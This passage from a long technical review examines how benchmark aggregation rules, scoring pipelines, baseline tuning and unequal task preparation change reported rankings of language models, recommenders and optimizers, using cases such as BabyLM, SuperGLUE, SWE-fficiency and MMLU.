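| BLiMP | 50.0 | 65.2 | 68.8 |
| BLiMP supplement | 50.0 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| EWoK | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| Entity Tracking (where objects are after several moves) | 20.0 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
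| COMPS (properties of new concepts) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Global PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 37.5 | 35.1 | 30.7 |
| Mean | 42.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 |

The models reliably do better than guessing only on BLiMP and its supplement. The other four tests make up four ninths of the overall score, but for models like these they add mostly noise. Stronger entries do better on some of them. On the public leaderboard, Entity Tracking scores ranged from 16.6 to 29.4 among the ten models.

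The hidden task in 2026 was Global PIQA. The organisers announced it shortly before the deadline so that teams could not tailor their models to it. The English version has 103 questions with four options and 100 with two, and each set counts for half the score. The score of a model that guesses has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the leaderboard scores, from 36.1 to 40.7, are hard to tell apart from guessing. Luck on this task adds a standard error of almost 0.4 points to the overall score, on which the leading model is 0.45 points ahead of the best model from another team.

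One of the GLUE tasks has a similar problem. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, all four models that *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* tests in the Strict track score exactly 63.46%, and always giving the most common answer scores 61.54%. These figures fit a test of 52 questions, where each answer is worth 1.9 points.

Yang and colleagues recognise that such close totals need more evidence. They trained two continuations of the same earlier model with different random seeds, and both did better on the full set of nine measures than ordinary further training did. This is better evidence for their method than first place on the leaderboard, although two runs are still a small sample.

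### What the grammar scores leave out

BLiMP has been in every edition, and its scores are often the highest in the table. Bazin and colleagues reviewed BabyLM entries alongside related studies to see what such scores imply about learning grammar. They found that models trained on up to 100 million words did much worse on some of the constructions linguists consider most informative about how children learn.

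Forming questions is one example. To turn "The boy who is tired is leaving" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and say "Is the boy who is tired leaving?" A learner who moved the first "is" would produce "Is the boy who tired is leaving?" Children rarely hear sentences that rule out this simpler method, so linguists have long debated how they learn the right one.

Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, which has 4,500 sentence pairs about constructions of this kind. On question formation they did barely better than chance, and training on 50 million words didn't help. In another study they review, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to follow the correct rule. The review covers a limited selection of studies, and the models that failed at question formation were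 not the BabyLM winners. GPT-BERT and similar models do better than GPT-2 on BLiMP, so they might also do better on question formation.

The BabyLM tests include some question formation, as one of five parts of the BLiMP supplement. In the 2023 overall score, that part counted for 1/17 of 50%, or 2.9%, so a model that improved from 50% to 90% on it would have gained only 1.2 points overall.

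## Re-analyses of published scores

Dropping one test from the 2023 BabyLM average puts Llama 2 ahead of the winner. Researchers have combined the scores of many systems on other benchmarks in different ways to find out how common such reversals are. The models' outputs stay the same, so any change in the ranking comes from the method of combining scores.

### Changing the set of subtasks

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible selection of subtasks from SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. There are 70 ways to choose four of its eight subtasks, and six different models came first depending on the choice. The order of the top three differed across almost 60 of the 70 selections.

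These counts exaggerate the instability because a swap between two nearly tied models produces a new ranking. Many of the models were variants of one architecture, so near-ties were probably common.

Kendall's rank correlation better shows how far two rankings differ. It is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Dehghani and colleagues used it on VTAB, an image benchmark with 19 subtasks, to compare the ranking of 32 models on each subtask with their ranking by overall score. The mean correlation was about 0.60, so on average the two rankings agreed on about 80% of pairs, but some correlations were negative. For seven learning methods on 46 Atari games, the mean was about 0.49.

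On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best average was not the best on any of the five subtasks in the comparison. Without the subtask on nested list operations, the leader is a model that was outside the top three overall. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging favours all-round models over the specialists that some users may need.

Zhang and Hardt later studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They found that the more the subtasks disagreed about the order of the models, the more the overall ranking changed after modifications that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant models. One reason is that when subtasks disagree, a model's leads and deficits cancel out, leaving the averages so close together that a small change can reverse their order. A benchmark made of near-copies of one test would have a very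 stable ranking but would cover only one ability, so some instability is to be expected in a benchmark that tests different abilities.

### Averaging scores or ranks

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, compared the arithmetic mean with the Borda count on more than 270,000 scores. On public leaderboards the two methods mostly agreed. The Kendall correlation was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for 15 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. Both methods put the same system first on all three. On XTREME, the system ranked third by the mean came sixth by Borda, but its average of 80.6 matched the next system's to one decimal place.

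The methods' results differed far more on nine datasets of machine-written summaries, image descriptions, dialogue and translations, where several metrics score every text. Colombo and colleagues compared the mean with two versions of Borda. The two-step version ranks the systems on each text, combines these ranks for each metric and then combines the results across metrics. The one-step version combines all the ranks at once. On eight of the nine datasets, the three methods produced three different winners. The correlation between the mean and the two-step version ranged from 0.01 to 0.52, probably because these metrics have very different scales, whereas most leaderboard metrics run from 0 to 100.

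To test how robust the methods are, Colombo and colleagues simulated scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks. Multiplying one task's scores by a constant changed the ranking by mean but not by Borda, as the definitions imply. They also reversed the order of the systems on some tasks. The mean's error passed 0.75 (where 1 is a complete reversal) once two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how clearly the systems differed. Two-step Borda's error stayed below that level with up to 10 or 11 tasks reversed. However, in most settings the reversed scores were also more spread out than the genuine ones, which gave them extra weight in the mean, so this test also partly measures sensitivity to scale.

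Rofin and colleagues applied eight voting rules, including Borda, to 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE. Two rules on GLUE and seven on SuperGLUE differed from the mean on first place, counting ties and one rule that found no winner. The human reference on GLUE ranked 15th by the mean but second under plurality, because people had the best score on several subtasks. On SuperGLUE, three of the rules put people first, so whether models have overtaken people on these benchmarks depends on the rule.

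Rofin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.41 between the mean and Borda on GLUE, much lower than the 0.92 that Colombo and colleagues report. The two papers used different selections of systems, but the 0.41 is probably a mistake. Rofin and colleagues' own results show that the two methods agree on which seven systems are at the top and which seven are at the bottom, so the methods must order 273 of the 435 pairs of systems the same way. For a correlation of 0.41, they would have to order about 128 of the other 162 pairs in opposite ways, although they rank the top four systems similarly.

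A further test counted the systems that could win under some weighting of the subtasks, where winning meant never losing a head-to-head vote among the subtasks. Ten of the 22 SuperGLUE systems qualified, but only nine of 97 on GLUE (a larger set than in the other tests).

Adding other kinds of measure can change the ranking much more. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven models by accuracy, computational efficiency and social bias together. DeBERTa had the highest average accuracy but came last under an unweighted Borda count, in which efficiency had the most influence because each task had four measures of it. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 each for efficiency and bias, DeBERTa came fifth.

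### Uneven performance within one benchmark

A benchmark that reports only one score may also contain easy and hard areas that nobody has labelled as subtasks. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used 36 models to look for such areas in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped questions for which the model predicted similar probabilities and measured how evenly it performed across the groups.

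Their measure, HARMONY, starts from each group's accuracy *a*ᵢ, its share *w*ᵢ of the questions and the model's overall accuracy *μ*. The first step is to calculate how close each group is to the overall accuracy:

*K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*) / *b*)²)

This is 1 if the group matches the overall accuracy and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The width *b* sets how fast it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the group accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02. The next step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results to add up to 1:

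*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*K*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ*K*ⱼ

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value for *k* groups:

HARMONY = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*

It is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one group has everything. These invented cases show how it behaves:

| Accuracy in three groups | Share of questions | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 68, 70, 72 | a third each | 0.98 |
| 50, 70, 90 | a third each | 0.98 |
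| 70, 70, 70 | 5/6, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.52 |
| 90, 50, 52 | 5/6, 1/12, 1/12 | 0.00 |

HARMONY correctly flags the model that scores 90 on one large group and about 50 on two small ones. But it does not distinguish a spread of 4 points from a spread of 40, because *b* grows with the spread. It also gives only 0.52 to a model that scores 70 on every group, even though the average describes each group perfectly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, not how much it varies, and they recommend reporting it alongside accuracy. A reader would still need the group scores to know how large the differences are.

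They illustrate HARMONY with two college-level tests and five sizes of the Qwen3 model. In biology, where HARMONY averaged 0.85, a model with a higher overall score did at least as well in all three groups of questions, with one exception. In physics, where it averaged 0.75, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than the 4-billion one (69.6% to 58.8%) but lower on special relativity (57.1% to 71.4%) and electromagnetism (66.7% to 83.3%). The percentages fit groups of 14 and six questions, so the gaps in these two subjects would be two answers and one answer.

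Uzunoğlu and colleagues then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing questions that were very similar to others. They removed a larger share from benchmarks with low HARMONY, about 24% at a value of 0.5 and 7% at 0.9. Accuracy stayed about the same on high-HARMONY benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often changed by a statistically significant amount on low-HARMONY ones such as PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

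Removing more questions could by itself cause larger changes, so they repeated the test, removing the same share of questions from every benchmark, with shares from 10% to 50%, and found the same pattern. They also grouped the questions by wording instead of by the models' predictions, and the two sets of HARMONY values had a correlation of 0.90.

The rebalanced score is not necessarily more accurate. Removing similar questions gives less weight to the most common kind, which is a mistake if users mostly ask that kind. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the procedure as a diagnosis and do not recommend it for building benchmarks.

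### A few tasks that decide the average

GSO and SWE-fficiency are benchmarks in which AI agents try to make existing software run faster. Both compare the agent's version with an expert's. GSO reports the percentage of its 102 tasks on which the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks. It divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the expert's to get a ratio *r*ᵢ, then takes a harmonic mean with a floor of 0.001:

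score = *N* / Σ [1 / max(*r*ᵢ, 0.001)]

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum. A task on which it is ten times as fast as the expert adds 0.1, and one with a ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and had the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the last would score 498 / 1,497 = 0.33, which is lower than the 0.50 for an agent that was half as fast as the expert on every task.

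Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, rescored eight entries that appear on both leaderboards, all of which use the same agent software with different models. In one test they raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum:

| Model | GSO (%) | SWE-fficiency, official | SWE-fficiency, floor 0.5 | Tasks faster than expert |
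|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 6.86 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80 | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63 | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

The higher floor changes six of the eight ranks. Claude Opus 4.5 drops from first to third, and Gemini 3 Pro rises from seventh to fourth.

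The reason is that each entry's ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum in the official formula. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a ratio of 0.00134 makes up 33.6% of the sum. If the model had matched the expert on that task, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225.

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards disagree on 9 of the 28 pairs of entries. When Chen and colleagues scored SWE-fficiency's outputs by GSO's rule, the number of disagreements fell to 6, so the scoring rule explains part of the disagreement and the tasks explain the rest. When they scored GSO's outputs by SWE-fficiency's rule, the number rose to 11.

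The harmonic mean still has a sensible interpretation, much like the one Smith gave for computer speeds. The inverse of *r*ᵢ is the agent's running time divided by the expert's. Leaving the floor aside, the sum of these inverses is the total time for a workload in which each of the expert's programs takes one second. SWE-fficiency treats a failed attempt as leaving the original program unchanged, so if the expert made that program 700 times as fast, the failure adds 700 seconds. If each of the *original* programs took one second instead, a failure would add only one second. The official score is reasonable for the first workload but misleading for the second, so users need to know which is closer to their own.

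Chen and colleagues say that severe failures deserve a penalty, and they don't propose 0.5 as the correct floor. They also found a problem that changing the average can't solve. When they reran the experts' programs three times on each of four types of cloud machine, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 passed the benchmarks' own validity checks every time.

### What counts as an answer

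Two columns labeled "accuracy" can use different denominators. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. In one task, models identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, and the scoring program leaves out any reply from which it cannot extract an answer. The program could extract answers from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. Both were correct, so the model's accuracy was 100.0%, but it would be 0.2% with all 1,000 questions in the denominator.

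This was an extreme case, but excluding unreadable answers also raised the scores of nine of the ten models on a task from another benchmark, in which models judge how severe a vulnerability is. When Berriche and colleagues rescored the same replies, counting unreadable ones as having the largest possible error, the nine scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

The rule for matching answers can have a similar effect. On a third benchmark, Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% when its reply had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it. On tasks that involved identifying the group behind an attack, different rules about aliases and related groups changed scores by up to 70 points.

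These differences affect an average but are not visible in it, and no choice of weights can correct for a column that measures the wrong thing. Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on SecEval, another of the eight benchmarks. Averaging that score with the 100.0% gives 54.8%, while averaging it with the 0.2% gives 4.9%.

### Whether to publish a single number

Anyone choosing one system must weigh the subtasks somehow, and an average does this in a way that others can check. If the organisers fix the formula before seeing the results, the average also limits selective reporting. Dehghani and colleagues describe fields such as recommender systems, where researchers have more freedom to choose their datasets and can end up fitting the test to the model. A fixed set of subtasks makes this harder.

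A single number also loses less information if the subtasks mostly measure the same thing. Berriche and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for shared patterns in a table, on the scores of their ten models on 23 tasks. One component explained 95.25% of the variance, and they conclude that most tasks separate strong models from weak ones in the same way. That conclusion may be too strong. They describe the table as tasks by models, with each column standardised. If the columns are models, standardising removes each model's overall level, and the component would then mainly show that the models score low on the same tasks. They also found that tasks on the same topic can rank the models quite differently, with Kendall correlations of only 0.29 and 0.24 for two such pairs.

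CALAMITA, a collaborative benchmark with more than 20 tasks for testing language models in Italian, deliberately omits an overall score. This avoids having to decide how many points on a translation task are worth one point on a reasoning task. It leaves that decision to readers, who may weigh the tasks differently without saying so, or quote only the tasks on which their preferred model does well.

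ImpactBench, a test of how chatbots affect the people who use them, publishes overall rankings but lets readers trace them back to individual metrics and conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) combined 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks and tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models succeeded in 68.7% of tests of whether they did something helpful, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and 53.1% of tests of whether they avoided harm.

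An overall success rate for ImpactBench therefore depends on the mix of metrics. It would be 60.9% if helpful behaviour and avoiding harm counted equally, and 57.8% if avoiding harm had 70% of the weight. Outside experts can propose new metrics, so the mix may change over time, and a model's score could rise or fall without any change in the model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested other weightings and combinations of benchmarks, which helps readers judge whether a model's lead depends on the mix.

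### Why re-analysis cannot pick the right ranking

Re-analysis can show that a ranking depends on a choice, but the scores cannot show which choice is right, because that depends on what the ranking is for. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct ranking to compare their voting rules against.

Colombo and colleagues removed tasks and compared each aggregation method's new ranking with the same method's ranking on all tasks. Borda did better than the mean, which shows that it is more consistent, but not that its ranking is correct. An alphabetical list would be even more consistent, though it ignores performance. In their simulations, Colombo and colleagues did have a correct ranking, but only because they assumed that all tasks share one true order of systems. The disagreements between real subtasks make that assumption doubtful.

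Some conclusions hold under every method. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks last of the eight models on GSO and on SWE-fficiency with either floor, so its position doesn't depend on the argument about harmonic means. Re-analysis can also expose plain mistakes, such as reporting two correct replies out of 1,000 as 100% accuracy.

Choosing between defensible rankings requires evidence from outside the table, such as records of what users do or results on new tasks. The two coding benchmarks provide a little such evidence. With the floor at 0.5, SWE-fficiency's ranking disagrees with GSO's on only 3 of 28 pairs, compared with 9 under the official formula. This suggests that the ranking with the higher floor carries over better to other tasks. But there are only eight entries, and GSO gives no credit for falling just short of the expert, so the rankings may agree partly because both rules limit how much a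 single failure can lower a score.

Re-analysis is more limited when the model's outputs are faulty. Neither 100.0% nor 0.2% is a good estimate of how well Gemma-4 identifies software weaknesses, because the scoring program could read almost none of its replies. Berriche and colleagues had to run the model again with standardised prompts, settings and answer extraction, and it then scored 70.9%.

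## Controlled experiments with retuned baselines and matched training data

Researchers have retrained or retuned competing systems under equal conditions to see how much of a published lead remains. Many of these experiments concern hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far a model's weights move at each step. Researchers usually tune a new method carefully while developing it, but they may run the baseline with settings that someone else chose for another purpose.

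### Retuned language models

The LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network design from 1997, was the usual baseline for language models in the mid-2010s. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by an automated search, had better published results. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) gave all three the same parameter limit and tuned their hyperparameters with the same program.

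The scores below are perplexities, where lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a pick from 60 equally likely words. Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 are collections of text. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

| | Penn Treebank, published earlier | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
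| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points on Penn Treebank, while the RHN improved by 3.2 and NAS by 4.3. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. On a third dataset, where models predict characters, the LSTM and the RHN tied, with NAS slightly behind.

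On Penn Treebank, repeated training with different random seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues consider a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM's 1.4-point lead over NAS is still weak evidence, because they tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, 0.2 better than NAS. On Wikitext-2, the LSTM beat NAS at every depth.

The same experiment shows how much hyperparameters tuned for another dataset can hurt a model's score. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with hyperparameters tuned for Penn Treebank, slightly worse than the retuned RHN. Tuning them for Wikitext-2 instead improved the score to 65.9.

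Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. However, *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a similar conclusion with a different training method. Its plain LSTM scored 57.3 on Penn Treebank.

### Simple recommenders against neural ones

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed neural networks for recommending a short list of items, such as products, films or articles, to users. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven papers' experiments, adding simple methods such as recommending what similar users had chosen, and tried 35 settings for each simple method.

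Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

One of the six was Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), from 2018. The table shows its hit rate on three datasets, which is how often an item that the user really chose, but which the researchers had hidden, appears among the top five recommendations:

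| | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |
| Best simple personalised method | 82.3% | 70.2% | 38.2% |
| Most popular items for everyone | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |

The middle row gives the best result from four methods on each dataset, but the same method was best on both CiteULike-a and Pinterest. On Epinions, CMN beat all four but lost to a list of the most popular items, which the CMN paper had not included as a baseline. A few items account for a much larger share of the activity on Epinions than on CiteULike-a, so recommending popular items works better there.

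Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods but ran the neural ones with their inventors' published settings, so the tuning was unequal in the other direction. They consider this appropriate because the data, code and test procedure were the same as in the original papers. Tuning the neural methods again might still have improved them. The study therefore shows that most of the published leads disappear against tuned baselines, but not that simple methods would win if both were tuned equally. The seven reproducible papers may also differ from the other 11.

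*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) covered 12 reproducible neural methods. Simple methods could outperform 11 of them, and none of the 12 was consistently better than older learning-based techniques such as matrix factorization.

### Speedups from new optimizers

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rivals with published speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedup was 1.4× for one, 2× for eight and 3× for one. A 2× speedup means that the new optimizer needs half as much training as AdamW.

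Several of these papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A rival optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a well-tuned version of it.

They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in three stages:

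1. For six combinations of model size and amount of training text, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's prediction error) by more than 0.003, and continued until no change helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best value depended on scale, and retuned only those in six further combinations.
3. They fitted curves to the best values and used them to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters, which were too expensive to tune fully.

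To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve for AdamW's loss against the amount of training text and read off how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the other optimizer needs

The largest speedup was about 1.4×, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the optimizers tested gave a speedup of only about 1.1×. A 2× speedup saves half of the training text, while 1.4× saves 29% and 1.1× saves 9%. The fastest optimizers also need extra computation at each step, which a good implementation can keep below 10%. An overhead close to 10% would cancel most of the training time saved by a 1.1× speedup.

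The best optimizer also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was best with shorter training, but Soap and Kron did better when the models trained on eight times the standard amount of text for their size. Rankings can also change during training, because loss curves may cross when the learning rate falls towards the end. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only fully trained models.

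They also tested three of the 1.2-billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks. The last column here is a recalculation without COPA, a test of causal reasoning:

| | Average of ten | COPA | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 67.15 | 85.00 | 65.17 |
| Nesterov AdamW | 66.70 | 81.00 | 65.11 |
| Muon | 66.98 | 84.00 | 65.09 |

AdamW has the highest average of the three models despite its higher loss, but nearly all of its lead over Nesterov AdamW comes from COPA. The COPA scores are whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 questions, so the lead depends on about four answers. The three models are practically tied on the other nine tests. This average is too noisy to show whether a 1.1× speedup has any practical benefit.

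The comparison at 1.2 billion parameters is less certain than the rest because Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings. They checked these settings against a full search only for AdamW with the smallest amount of text, where the loss was within 0.003 of the best the search found.

Tuning the baseline does not always make a comparison fair. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its software did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With full shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

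### Giving every model the same task data

Language models also differ in how much their training has prepared them for a particular kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as using knowledge of the test to choose training data. For example, developers may add multiple-choice questions to the training text without including any from the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard this as acceptable or at least unavoidable, but it gives some models an advantage.

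They studied 56 base models, which are models without later training as chatbots, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers began to report such practices around then. The adjustment works like this:

1. Estimate each model's training compute *C* as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
2. Test all the models, and estimate how much better the newer ones do than older ones with the same compute.
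3. Fine-tune every model on the same task data, making three passes. For multiple-choice tests, this was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks. For mathematics, it was about 600,000 worked problems.
4. Test all the models again and repeat the estimate.

The estimate in steps 2 and 4 comes from fitting this equation:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the chance level, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than chance, and *α* is how quickly accuracy then rises with compute. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

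On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the lead was 7.3 points before the adjustment. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it was 19.1 points. The table gives the size of the gap on these and five other benchmarks:

| | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
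| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Older models improved far more than newer ones from the same fine-tuning, which is expected if the newer models had already seen similar material. The newer models' lead on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 shrank but did not disappear, possibly because the fine-tuning data did not suit those tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the multiple-choice training questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after fine-tuning and was no longer significant.

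They also tested whether they could create the same kind of lead on purpose by fine-tuning some copies of the older models on the task data and leaving others unchanged. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received the full adjustment, the gap was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the lettered options from MMLU cut the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. This suggests that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, and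 that memorised test items were not the main cause of their lead.

The adjustment assumes that the fine-tuning is long enough for earlier preparation to stop mattering, and that task data has much the same effect after the main training as during it. The experiments support both assumptions for MMLU and GSM8K, but less clearly for MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5.

Controlling for training compute also hides progress in getting smaller models to perform as well as larger ones. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well, which counts as little progress per unit of training compute. But the newer model is about a ninth of the size, so it takes much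 less compute to run.

### Rankings after equal preparation

Model rankings can also differ between benchmarks because the models were unequally prepared for them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings. They tried three learning rates for each model and benchmark, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

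After the fine-tuning, the average Kendall correlation between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The change was especially large for NQ-Open, a question-answering test whose average correlation with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

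Zhang and Hardt found that overall rankings are less stable when subtasks rank models differently. The fine-tuning experiment suggests that the subtask rankings differ partly because of differences in training data, and that the models' underlying abilities vary less across tasks than their scores imply.

Fine-tuning might instead have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text before fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so much of the later order existed beforehand. For models already trained to follow instructions, the correlation was only 0.51.

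The high agreement may not extend to closely matched models. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size alone probably puts many pairs in the same order on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because fine-tuning gave odd results, such as no improvement for more than a fifth of the models.

The choice of fine-tuning data can also affect benchmark scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

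One proposed adjustment needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example to learn the format. It then trains on the test questions without the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. Changing the labelled example changed accuracy on MATH500 by less than one point. Training on half the questions also raised scores on the other half by nearly the same amount, so the gains did not depend on having seen the particular questions.

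Wang and Heckel then applied this to versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained further to reason better. In the published results, these versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. The lead almost vanished once every model had received the adjustment, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

The result shows that a short adjustment that uses little compute can produce most of the improvement from the earlier training, so the adjusted model is a stricter baseline than the untrained original. This does not mean the earlier training was useless, because the adjustment is itself a form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as was some of the training it was meant to assess.

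### Trivial baselines on grammar tests

A very simple baseline can show whether a test score requires the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, ran several on BLiMP, where a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. One baseline adds up how common each word in a sentence is and ignores word order. The n-gram models predict each word from the few words before it. All the models in this table used the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus, and each row gives the best version:

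| | BLiMP |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 54.3% |
| Word frequency | 66.3% |
| N-gram model | 63.4% |
| LSTM | 66.1% |
| GPT-BERT | 79.6% |

The scoring program counted ties as correct. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 subtasks, the two sentences consist of the same words in a different order, so a list of word counts, which ignores order, gives them equal scores and is marked correct on every pair. The table therefore does not show that an LSTM with 39 million parameters learned no more about grammar than the word counts contain.

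Without those 22 subtasks, the word-frequency baseline scores 49.8%. This accounts for its original score almost exactly:

(22 × 100% + 45 × 49.8%) / 67 = 66.3%

If ties counted as half correct, it would score 49.9%, the same as guessing. The LSTM's score would be about 16 points higher. The random baseline's 54.3% is also suspicious, because random guesses on tens of thousands of pairs should come much closer to 50%. That baseline or the scoring may have another fault.

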